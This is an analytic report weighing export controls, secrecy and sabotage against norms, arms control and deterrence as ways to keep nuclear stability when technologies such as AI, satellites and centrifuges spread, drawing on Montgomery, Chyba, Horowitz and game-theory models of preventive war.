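# Stopping military technology from spreading, or containing it afterwards: which better preserves strategic stability

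## Strategic stability, and the two ways of dealing with technology that spreads

New military technologies seldom stay with the state that first makes them. Rivals buy them, steal them, or work them out for themselves once someone has shown it can be done. Much of what armed forces now want, such as semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI), comes from civilian firms that sell worldwide, which makes the spread harder to stop. A state that fears what a rival might do with a technology can respond in two broad ways. Prevention means trying to stop or delay the spread through export controls, secrecy, security against theft, or sabotage. Containment means accepting the spread and trying to limit the harm through norms, arms control, hotlines, deterrence and defences. The choice matters most among states with nuclear weapons, where a change in technology can give one side a reason to strike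 first.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in striking first in a crisis or in racing to build more arms. Scholars have never settled on a single definition, as Chyba (2020) acknowledges in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* before choosing one. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, divides the idea into three parts. First-strike stability means that neither side can destroy so many of the other's weapons that it would escape retaliation. Crisis stability means that leaders under pressure do not use nuclear weapons, either on purpose or because of a false alarm or a breakdown in command, even when war is near or already under way. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to answer the other's weapons with more of its own, in a cycle that costs money and can end in forces better suited to striking first. Horowitz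 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts first-strike stability at the centre and adds that war can still happen under stable conditions, but only if somebody wants it.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals have 100 missile launchers each. If one side attacks and destroys 80 of the other's, 20 remain to retaliate, and 20 nuclear missiles are enough to ruin any country. Neither government gains by attacking first, so both can wait out a crisis. Now suppose better sensors let the attacker destroy 98 launchers instead of 80. The attacker may hope to shoot down the two remaining missiles, or may persuade itself that a government with two missiles left will not dare to fire them.

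Missile defence makes the difference between 20 missiles and two larger than it looks. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to the blogger pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Firing two interceptors at each of 20 missiles would let about four through, while firing 22 at each of two missiles would almost certainly stop both, if the missiles carried single warheads and no decoys.

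The side under threat can also work out that it has 100 launchers if it fires now and two if it waits. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describe this pressure with the old phrase "use them or lose them". The attacker knows that its rival feels this pressure, so it has a further reason to hurry, even if neither side wants a war.

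*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper mostly about the race to build advanced AI, includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the victim completely, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, I the cost of mounting the strike, and V what the attacker hopes to gain. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives

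V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

As π rises, the prize needed to justify an attack shrinks. Applying this to the 100 launchers, and assuming that each one's fate is independent of the others' and ignoring I, an 80 per cent chance of destroying each launcher gives a chance of about two in ten billion of destroying all 100. The prize would have to be worth some five billion times the damage from retaliation. At 98 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is 13 per cent, and the prize needs to be worth only six and a half times the damage. At 99.5 per cent, a prize worth two-thirds of the damage is enough. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures are not independent (one broken communications link could spare dozens of launchers). But nearly all the danger comes from the last few percentage point increases in the chance of destroying each launcher. The formula also assumes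 that waiting is safe, which is not true for a government that expects to be attacked.

The same arithmetic leads to arms races. To keep 20 launchers when an enemy can destroy 98 per cent of them, a state needs 1,000 instead of 100. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described how states build up their forces to offset a rival's improvements in tracking. Ellison and colleagues list five ways to protect a second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state can build more weapons, hide them, move them, harden their shelters, or loosen the rules for launch. Loosening the rules needs no new hardware, but it is the option most likely to turn a false alarm into a war. Treaties used to reduce some of this pressure, but New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging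 Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty-based approach can work again among three nuclear "peers", the United States, Russia and China.

### Chyba's three tests

Most new weapons do not change these numbers much. Chyba, who teaches astrophysics and international affairs at Princeton, offers three tests for identifying the technologies that might.

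A technology that advances faster than diplomats can negotiate will escape arms control, at least for a while. One that is cheap, commercially useful and requires little tacit knowledge (know-how learned through practice rather than from documents) will reach the other major powers quickly. This can be good for stability, since it shortens any first mover's advantage. Visibility also matters, because a state that cannot see its rival's progress tends to assume the worst. A missile defence needs tests that rivals can watch, whereas progress in cyber weapons or government AI can stay hidden.

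On deterrence and defence, Chyba asks whether an attack with the technology could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear reply, whether the victim could tell who was responsible, and whether ordinary use might look like preparation for a first strike. A cyber intrusion into a command network, for instance, looks much the same whether the intruder wants to gather intelligence or disable the network. Chyba also asks how the threatened state could respond, and whether its defences would increase or reduce stability.

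The remaining test is how a technology affects decisions in a crisis. Some technologies make a first strike more promising. Others reduce the time leaders have to think, deprive them of information, or give them better information. Chyba also draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems will eventually fail badly if their parts interact in complicated ways and too fast for people to intervene.

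Whether a technology is destabilising can depend on how a state deploys it. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads are destabilising in silos because an enemy can destroy many warheads with one or two of its own, which tempts it to strike first. The same missiles don't create that temptation on submarines that nobody can find, though they may still make the other side fear an overwhelming attack.

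AI does badly on the pace test. It develops quickly, civilian firms drive much of that development, and Chyba found it hard to imagine a workable inspection regime. Nuclear forces change slowly by comparison. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that work on the first of America's new class of missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up weapons research in general, a state's deterrent could become outdated before the state can rebuild it. How AI does on the other two tests depends on the use, and most of the literature focuses on three uses.

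### Finding hidden forces

Accurate warheads have made missile silos vulnerable, so Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on trucks. To threaten those trucks, an attacker would need images of vast areas, taken day and night and in all weather, and AI to search them almost as they arrive. The satellites are getting cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites, launched from 1986, with SkySats, operated by the American firm Planet. The SPOT satellites weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and resolved objects ten metres across. SkySats weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million and resolve objects half a metre across. Twenty-one SkySats pass over a given target six times a day on average, and Planet plans up to 30 daily passes.

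Thirty passes a day still leave 48 minutes between pictures, enough for a truck at 40 kilometres an hour to travel 32 kilometres. Horowitz argues more broadly that knowing a launcher's position at one moment is of little use. The attacker must follow all the launchers at once, pass their positions to weapons, and hit them before they move, against an enemy who is trying to hide. But Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, as pimpale notes, so tracking matters only once the defender is on alert, and in a surprise attack the launchers would be in known places.

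Submarines are the better insurance, and recent evidence about their safety is fairly reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies said to threaten missile submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, improves detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains from it and judges a real threat highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to the abstract of an earlier talk by Sanchez at MIT, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the present technical limits, while detection from space or by laser would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, observes that the same undersea technologies can also help a submarine protect itself. However, Sanchez's judgement of AI sonar rests on the unclassified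 literature, and any forecast over decades depends on a guess about the pace of AI. Horowitz, who is also sceptical of the threat, accepts that the risk grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the more worried view, but it also shows that an attacker would have to prevent launch on warning (firing on sensor data, before any warhead has landed), destroy the submarines and deal with everything else at the same time. Pimpale argues that missile defence could intercept any missiles that survive, if AI cuts costs enough to pay for thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. This relies on a highly speculative assumption about prices. When Ellison and colleagues surveyed 25 security experts, 24 per cent rated AI's effect on a disarming first strike at four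 or five out of five, compared with 68 per cent for hypersonic missiles and 62 per cent for space systems.

Fear of a capability can do damage even if the capability never arrives. Chyba expects that a surveillance network would unsettle Russia and China even if it worked poorly or its owner had built it for something else. Some of their likely responses, such as decoys, would not harm crisis stability. But jamming the satellites could look like the start of an attack, and adopting a policy of launch on warning would leave less room for error. Ellison and colleagues likewise report an expert view that AI's main effect comes from the uncertainty around it.

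### Speeding up decisions

A missile launched from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about 14 minutes, according to a figure Chyba takes from the Chinese analyst Li Bin, so faster ways to detect and check a launch are attractive. American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Horowitz agrees that quicker recognition could give leaders more time to think.

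AI could also replace human judgment. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no set of real ones to train it on. People also tend to defer to machines that are usually right, so a future officer in Petrov's position might accept a false alarm.

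It is not known which effect will be stronger. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the evidence does not support a strong claim, "or even a weak one", about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that AI is nonetheless being integrated into nuclear systems before safeguards are under way.

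Horowitz is optimistic mainly because he thinks leaders want control over escalation and dislike limiting their own options, but some of his own work challenges this reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, a government might deliberately give up some control to make its threats more credible.

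### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision could affect stability, for example by carrying nuclear warheads. Russia has spoken of an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, that could in theory lie off an enemy coast for years, though Horowitz reports disputes over how far along it is and whether it exists. The United States chose to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. For a country with few launchers, an uncrewed craft that stays out for months might make retaliation more certain and so help stability, but it would have nobody on board to notice a mistake.

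The other way is through conventional war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could strike command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly. Even without such attacks, a government that fears losing a fast war before it can make decisions may give field commanders launch authority in advance. Montgomery thought in 2020 that armed forces would hold back from full autonomy because they are conservative and like to keep control. But he thought states more willing to take risks might adopt it to offset an opponent's lead. Horowitz similarly argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike forces, the less it needs to take risks with AI, which makes North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more likely to do so than the United States. So a technology that makes launchers easier to find may also push their owner into riskier automation.

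### From invention to transformation

None of this follows automatically when a rival acquires a technology. AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and also an enabling technology, one that speeds up innovation in many fields, as steam engines and semiconductors did. Advances in an enabling technology can also speed up further advances in the technology itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how whoever leads in AI could use that lead to build still better AI and pull ahead in other fields, perhaps too fast for anyone to catch up while the growth lasts. Still, getting from the laboratory to a changed balance of forces is a long process, and Montgomery describes its stages.

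Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or the knowledge behind it, to actors that did not have it. Montgomery sums up the ways this happens as "buy, beg, steal or copy". A state can buy the product or the company, as the Chinese firm Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka. It can also get help from a friendly government, spy, or try to match a technology it has seen work, as Russia and China did after American stealth aircraft flew in the 1991 Gulf War.

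Adoption means putting the technology into working use, and many recipients stall at this stage. They may lack money, trained people, supporting industries or tacit knowledge. China tried to match America's F-22 fighter with the help of stolen data, Russian and Israeli assistance, foreign investment and sample aircraft, but according to Montgomery, the plane it produced still had worse stealth, engines and electronics.

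Transformation is the last stage, in which a state changes its forces, doctrine and organisation so that the technology alters its military power. Armed forces often resist these changes. Britain's navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but, as Chyba recounts, long treated it as a scout for its battleships. Japan and the United States saw that carriers could change sea power, built their fleets accordingly, and gained more from the invention than Britain did.

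Montgomery concludes that much diffusion will have little or no net effect on stability, and that some will improve it, for example when the recipient uses the technology for defence. Chyba's warning about perception is a reason for some caution, because a rival may react to a state's adoption of a technology even if the adoption has not really worked.

### The tools, and four questions

Prevention works mostly on the early stages of this chain. Its main tools are:

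- Export controls: a government forbids or licenses sales of listed goods, software and know-how.
- Secrecy: a state or firm keeps back designs, results, or the fact that something works.
- Security against theft: laboratories and companies guard their networks, staff and premises.
- Investment rules: regulators block or vet foreign purchases of sensitive firms.
- End-use monitoring: the seller checks that a civilian product stays in civilian hands.
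- Security by design: the maker builds limits on misuse into the product.
- Sabotage: a state damages the recipient's equipment, or corrupts its supplies, before adoption succeeds.

Containment starts from the assumption that the technology is already out:

- Norms: states agree, formally or by habit, that certain uses are unacceptable.
- Confidence-building measures: rivals take voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, to avoid misreading each other.
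- Distinction: a state shows that its programme is civilian, for instance by admitting inspectors.
- Arms control: rivals accept limits on weapons or their use, with or without verification.
- Deterrence: a state threatens a response that would make use of the technology too costly.
- Defences: a state hides, hardens or disperses what the technology threatens, or learns to defeat it.

Montgomery argues that prevention offers most of the opportunities for preserving stability, but that policymakers must weigh its downsides against the likelihood of instability. This report tests that claim against six cases: nuclear technology, the export controls of the Cold War and the 1990s, armed drones, AI chips, AI models, and military AI already in use. It applies the same four questions to each case.

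1. How long did the measures delay the spread, compared with when the recipient would have got the technology anyway?
2. What did the delay cost, in lost trade, strained alliances, or encouragement to rivals to build their own?
3. What did recipients do with the technology: leave it idle, adopt it, or transform their forces around it?
4. What could other states still do to limit the harm once the technology had spread?

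## The argument that prevention does more for stability than containment

In the recommendations of *Double or Nothing?*, Montgomery writes that, as with weapons of mass destruction, "most of the opportunities for preserving strategic stability come from prevention of diffusion", and fewer come from containing a technology afterwards. Most of the paper covers the obstacles that stop a technology from changing a rival's forces. He also wants policymakers to weigh the likelihood of instability against the cost, because many technologies that spread will never become threats. The recipient does not transform its forces, or takes so long that stability hardly suffers.

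The claim is about opportunities, so it could be true even if containment did more good overall. A government might have a dozen chances to stop a technology from spreading and miss them all, while one hotline averts a war.

### How a technology reaches a rival's forces

The claim rests on Montgomery's model of diffusion, adoption and transformation. Its four pathways (buy, beg, steal or copy) transfer different amounts of technology and knowledge. A buyer gets goods and sometimes a whole company. Help from a friendly government can transfer the most, because visiting experts train their counterparts in person and pass on tacit knowledge. A thief gets documents but may not trust them. The leaders of the Soviet bomb project kept the stolen American plans from their own designers and used them mainly to check the designers' work, and a shortage of uranium held the project back more than the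 design did. Copying requires only the knowledge that something works.

Experts can also sell what they know. China hired a designer of the American B-2 bomber to work remotely on a stealthy exhaust for a cruise missile. Montgomery thinks controlling access to such people is "probably the best export control of all".

Blocking investment in one country can shift it to others. After the United States changed its investment rules, Chinese investment there fell sharply in 2018, but it held fairly steady in Europe and rose steeply in Canada.

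The table arranges the model by stage.

| Stage | What slows the recipient | Where policy can act |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Refusals by sellers, guarded secrets | Export controls, cyber security, investment rules |
| Adoption | Complex technology, weak industry or finances, missing tacit knowledge, unfamiliar ways of organising | Sabotage, end-use monitoring |
| Transformation | Military resistance, complicated existing systems, poor governance, no strategic motive | Norms, confidence-building |
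| Effect on stability | Progress by the other side in the meantime | Distinction, arms control |

Governments can do little about most of the factors in the middle column. The F-35 fighter, for instance, works fully only within a network of other American systems, so a buyer needs much more than the aircraft. Even the United States had trouble getting its F-22s to send data to its F-35s. The recipient's motives are the main thing outsiders can change at the later stages.

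Enabling technologies avoid some of these obstacles because troops can start using them before anyone rewrites doctrine. In the 1991 Gulf War, American soldiers taped commercial GPS receivers to their dashboards to navigate the desert, and troops in Iraq later used email and chat to keep track of battles. The more uses a technology has, the more likely someone in the field is to find a military one.

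Montgomery names five kinds of measure that limit diffusion and four that stabilise the outcome. The list leaves out deterrence and defences, the two containment tools that a state can use without anyone else's consent. Including them would give containment six kinds of measure to prevention's five.

### A claim borrowed from weapons of mass destruction

The claim's only support is a footnote to the Pentagon's *Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Department of Defense, 2014). Montgomery argues by analogy with that document and does not measure anything. He may also be citing his own work. His biography lists writing a new strategy on this subject among his duties during a Pentagon fellowship, and a diagram in the 2014 document is marked "AHM 2013", which fits his initials.

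The strategy set three goals: no new possessors, no use, and the smallest possible effects from any use. The foreword said that tight budgets had led the Department of Defense to focus on preventing acquisition and countering the most likely threats. The strategy separated work to "Prevent Acquisition" from work to "Contain and Reduce Threats", and it gave three reasons for acting early: a state's intentions can still change, supply networks have hubs that a government can target, and early measures reduce the need for later ones with higher political, military and humanitarian risks. These reasons are sensible, but the department gave no figures on how often prevention or containment had worked.

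The strategy also did not clearly separate prevention from containment. It listed defences and sanctions under both, since a defence that makes a weapon less useful also makes it less worth acquiring. Some of the benefit it attributed to prevention therefore comes from tools that would be just as useful after a weapon had spread.

The analogy is also weak because nuclear weapons have no civilian buyers, whereas semiconductors and software have millions of civilian users. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, so stopping even one transfer is worth great effort, but one more transfer of chips or software seldom matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons in being a general-purpose technology. Many scholars still find the comparison compelling because nuclear weapons also forced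 states to rethink strategy in the face of a global danger. But Montgomery's claim requires governments to have similar control over supply, which similar stakes do not guarantee, and he himself describes past attempts to control high-performance computing and encryption as failures.

By 2023 the Pentagon's emphasis had shifted. The fact sheet for the Department of Defense's *2023 Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes renewed competition with two states that already have a range of these weapons. Preventing new threats is still one of the strategy's four priorities, alongside defending the homeland, deterring use, and enabling American forces to prevail amid chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. But the list of planned actions begins with deterring use and preparing forces to fight in such conditions, while preventing proliferation comes fifth out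 of six, in the same item as responding to use. The actions may not be listed in order of importance. Even so, a department whose main rivals already have the weapons has to plan for containment, regardless of its view of prevention.

### Reasons to act early

There are better arguments for the claim than Montgomery's. One is that suppliers are usually fewer than eventual holders. If each supplier independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an export ban, there is an 86 per cent chance that three suppliers will all keep to it, but only a 36 per cent chance that twenty will. Recipients can also become suppliers, as Pakistan's nuclear network did when it sold centrifuge technology to Libya, so the odds of a ban holding get worse with delay.

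This argument is strongest for technologies that depend on a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can make and buyers cannot easily replace. It is weaker for technologies with a broad civilian base. Montgomery points out that Germany has become a leading developer of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and that its economy depends on exports. An American ban on such machines would achieve little without German help.

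Another argument is that spread is hard to reverse. A government that blocks a sale can allow it later, but one that goes ahead cannot make the buyer forget what it has learned. This gives a cautious government some reason to wait even when the expected harm is small. The argument applies less to equipment that needs spare parts, updates and maintenance. The United States refused Turkey the F-35 after Turkey acquired Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and a foreign air force that already flies an American aircraft still depends on American support. Montgomery asks whether exports might even give the seller leverage that a ban would not, by making the buyer dependent, discouraging it from inventing its own version, or allowing monitoring and sabotage.

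Some forms of containment, including arms control and most confidence-building, also need a rival's agreement, while prevention needs only the suppliers'. Agreement with a rival is especially hard to reach on technologies that are difficult to inspect. Montgomery thinks states could show that their 3D printing is civilian, but doubts they could do the same for most uses of autonomy. However, a state can disperse its launchers, harden its networks or threaten retaliation without a rival's agreement. Prevention also still needs the agreement of allies whose firms would lose sales and of neutral countries that could make the goods instead.

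The case for acting early also faces the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still shape or stop it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and armies depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Prevention therefore works best when a government is least able to weigh the likelihood of instability, as Montgomery asks it to do.

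His own paper shows how easily such judgements go wrong. He quotes a 2015 article warning that people would soon print nuclear weapons at home, and sensibly concludes that 3D printing will affect strategic stability only at the margin. A government that had acted on the headline would have spent money to prevent very little. But he also wrote in 2020 that computer vision and AI were still in their infancy, citing a 2012 blog post. That judgement now looks wrong, and a government that relied on it would have missed its chance to act early.

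The right choice may depend on how fast the technology moves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technologies that make it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help inspectors detect such work. If the aids to proliferation grow moderately, a huge investment in detection can keep up with them. If AI transforms the field, extra spending on detection achieves less and less, and limiting the spread of the enabling technologies and reducing demand for nuclear weapons look more effective. The model assumes that the aids to proliferation grow along a smooth curve while detection improves in steps, which makes delay dangerous. This gives some support to prevention, but only if the technology moves fast, and governments have to choose before they know whether it will.

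### When the stronger side would rather fight

Prevention can also mean war. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that bargain repeatedly over something valuable. State A has a new weapon and state B does not. A can accept a division of the prize or go to war. War ends the bargaining. The winner takes everything from then on, and both sides suffer from the destruction in every later round. If they stay at peace, B has some chance of getting the weapon before the next round. It will then be stronger and will demand a larger share, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The most B can do is let A have everything in the meantime.

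One of the paper's numerical examples shows how this can lead to war. The prize is worth 1 per round, and a payoff one round later counts for 10 per cent less. A has a 90 per cent chance of winning while it alone has the weapon, and a 50 per cent chance once both have it. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per round.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per round, which is worth 8 in total after discounting. If it stays at peace, it gets at most 1 per round until B acquires the weapon. After that, B could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so A has to give up 0.4 and keeps 0.6 per round, which is worth 6 in total from that point. If B has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapon each round, the best possible peace is worth

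V = (1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 6) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.4

to A. This is less than 8, so A attacks. Now suppose that export controls halve B's chance to 10 per cent. The same calculation gives 8.1, and A prefers peace. The tipping point is about 11 per cent.

The general condition for war is

p − a + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × (s − c) > 1

where p is A's present chance of victory, a is A's cost of war, δ is the weight on the next round's payoff (0.9 here), λ is B's chance of getting the weapon each round, s is the fall in A's chance of victory if B gets it, and c is the cost of war to both sides together. Since p − a is always below 1, war cannot happen unless s is larger than c. An advance that shifts the balance by less than the cost of fighting over it is not worth a war, however likely it is to spread.

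With these numbers, slowing the spread keeps the peace, which supports Montgomery, but containment can do the same. Suppose that spread stays at 20 per cent per round, and that A builds defences that raise its chance of victory after B gets the weapon from 50 to 60 per cent. Peace is then worth 8.1 to A, as much as if controls had halved the rate of spread. Bas and Coe do not include this option, arguing that for the most consequential technologies, such as firearms and nuclear weapons, no amount of extra arming could have made up for the shift. That is plausible for the atomic bomb, but less so for most technologies that governments now worry about.

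The model also shows a danger in treating the spread of a technology as a disaster. A attacks because it expects to lose its advantage, so controls keep the peace only while A believes they are working. If B's chance of success rises over time, A may do best to put off the losses of war and strike when B is close. With good intelligence, A can tell when B is close, which gives B a reason to hide its progress. Monitoring can therefore help prevention but also make a well-timed attack more likely, although inspections that confirm slow progress can reassure A. The model always predicts peace once both sides have the weapon.

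War can even start before either side has the weapon. In another of the paper's examples, B has a 25 per cent chance of getting it in each round and A has a 1 per cent chance. A attacks immediately, though neither side would have attacked once one of them had it.

Bas and Coe illustrate the model with three historical cases. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand got muskets from European traders and attacked tribes to the south that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, killed or displaced enough people to cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes wanted to attack before their rivals got muskets too, though a sudden advantage would have been tempting even if permanent.

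The United States, by contrast, let its nuclear monopoly end. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by about 1953, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe use their model to suggest that Washington was putting off a decision it thought it had years to make. Historians usually emphasise the toll of a preventive war or moral objections to it, and Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot settle the question. Their third case is the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Some historians argue that Israel attacked first because it feared an Egyptian strike on its nuclear programme, but others dispute this. The three cases show why a government that relies on prevention needs to decide in advance what it will do if prevention fails, though none of them tests the model.

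### Acquiring a weapon without gaining power

The main evidence against the need for prevention is that few recipients quickly turn a new technology into military power. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), offers one explanation. According to a *Book Review* of the book, a state will succeed in adopting a major innovation only if it has more money and organisational capacity than the innovation requires. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power because only strong states can afford them, while cheap ones threaten the most powerful states. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first adopter a longer lead.

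If this is right, prevention matters most for technologies that are cheap and easy to adopt, which are often the hardest to stop because many countries can make them. Technologies that are expensive and hard to adopt are easier to control, but most states would fail to adopt them anyway.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put more weight on the technology itself. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite far better access to foreign designs. Chinese hackers had broken in to steal secrets in 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to a passage from the article that appears in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). Gilli and Gilli explain this by arguing that weapons have become so complex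 that imitation no longer saves time or money. In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview about the article, they argue that this complexity has greatly reduced the value of industrial espionage and reverse engineering.

Montgomery relies on this article for his verdict on the J-20, China's counterpart to the F-22. The verdict dates from 2019 and does not cover later versions of the aircraft. It also rests on a demanding standard, since a country can change the balance in its own region without equaling the best American fighter, especially if it can build many aircraft.

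The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019) raised a more serious objection. Export controls stop private firms and third countries from voluntarily passing technology to China, and intellectual property law limits access to parts of the industrial base that an imitator needs. Some of China's difficulty may therefore result from prevention, which would make it poor evidence that prevention is unnecessary. The Diplomat added that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers legally acquire advanced technology. This is a real gap, because China's fighter programme had Russian and Israeli help. Separating the effect of complexity from that of controls would require a comparable country that faced no controls, which the J-20 case does not provide.

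Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article, and *International Security* published their exchange with the Gillis as *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz and the Gillis had already clashed over a 2014 article in which the Gillis examined adoption-capacity theory and the role of tactical incentives in the spread of suicide terrorism. Horowitz answered that article, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) replied in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. The disagreement matters for policy. A government should concentrate its controls on capable recipients if money and organisation decide who succeeds, but it should ask which technologies are simple enough to copy if complexity decides.

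Neither account is very reassuring about software. A copied program runs as well as the original, whereas someone who steals the blueprints of a fighter still has to build it. The remaining difficulty is reorganising a military around the software.

### Ten technologies at four stages

*Shifting sands of strategic stability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies by van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), compares four stages at which governments could intervene. Production means being able to make a weapon technology at home, and proliferation means getting it from someone else. Deployment depends on having the necessary bases, platforms and technical skills. Employment depends on whether a military's organisation, its doctrine and prevailing norms allow it to use the weapon. The researchers drew on published research, expert interviews, team discussions and an outside review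 to rate how easily each of ten technologies passes each stage. The table counts the ratings and gives examples of the controls they propose.

| Stage | Low | Medium | High | Examples of proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 6 | 3 | 1 | Advance notice of missile tests, industry codes of conduct, security rules for software developers |
| Proliferation | 2 | 7 | 1 | Specific export lists with constant updates, "know your vendor" laws for sellers of hacking services, contract terms that restrict experts |
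| Deployment | 3 | 6 | 1 | Sites closed to nuclear-armed missiles, minimum distances between objects in space, early warning kept separate from command systems |
| Employment | 4 | 2 | 4 | Pledges not to attack command systems, rules for human control, deterrence |

Production is the hardest stage for most states. Six of the ten technologies rate low for production, including anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI. The ratings cover only uses serious enough to affect strategic stability, so they exclude simple armed drones and minor hacking tools. Technologies spread more easily once somebody has made them. Only hypersonic missiles and missile defence rate low for proliferation, mainly because they have few civilian applications. Offensive cyber capabilities rate high because customs officers have little to inspect.

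Van Hooft and colleagues conclude that arms control is moving from controlling the basic inputs to production towards limiting proliferation and military use. They still want export controls, but warn that these are becoming harder to design, apply and verify for goods that are dual-use, very small or intangible. For cyber weapons, AI and autonomous weapons, they see more promise in limiting the spread of expertise, which is close to Montgomery's view about people with expert knowledge. At the deployment stage, the numerical limits of older treaties do not suit software because it cannot be counted. Much of what remains is confidence-building, which they admit will be difficult while trust between the major powers is low.

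By a rough count, 50 of the study's 80 or so proposals concern deployment and employment. This fits poorly with the idea that most of the opportunities come before a technology spreads. It doesn't refute that idea, because proposals are easy to make, and the ratings describe how easily a technology passes each stage, not how well a control would work there.

The ratings are more useful for comparing technologies. Hypersonic missiles rate low for production and proliferation, medium for deployment and high for employment. Few states can make or obtain them, but a major power that has them can use them with almost no change to its organisation or doctrine. If controls fail at the early stages, little else would prevent their use. AI rates low for production, medium for proliferation and deployment, and low for employment. Its employment rating is low because armed forces have to reorganise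 and change their doctrine to use it. If that February 2022 assessment still holds, other states would have more time to respond after military AI spreads than after hypersonic missiles do.

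## Nuclear enrichment and reprocessing: supplier controls, sabotage and strikes

Montgomery took his claim from the Pentagon's 2014 strategy on weapons of mass destruction, so nuclear weapons ought to be the best case for it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Prevention seems to have worked, though supplier controls are only one possible reason.

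### Why the material is the chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges. These spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Plutonium forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor, and reprocessing uses chemistry to separate it from the rest of the spent fuel.

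Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe the centrifuge as the workhorse of the international enrichment industry, which makes fuel for power stations. Power stations need uranium enriched to only 3 to 5 per cent, against about 90 per cent for weapons, but producing that fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 140, 60 per cent another 23, and 90 per cent only four more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but the pattern is the same.

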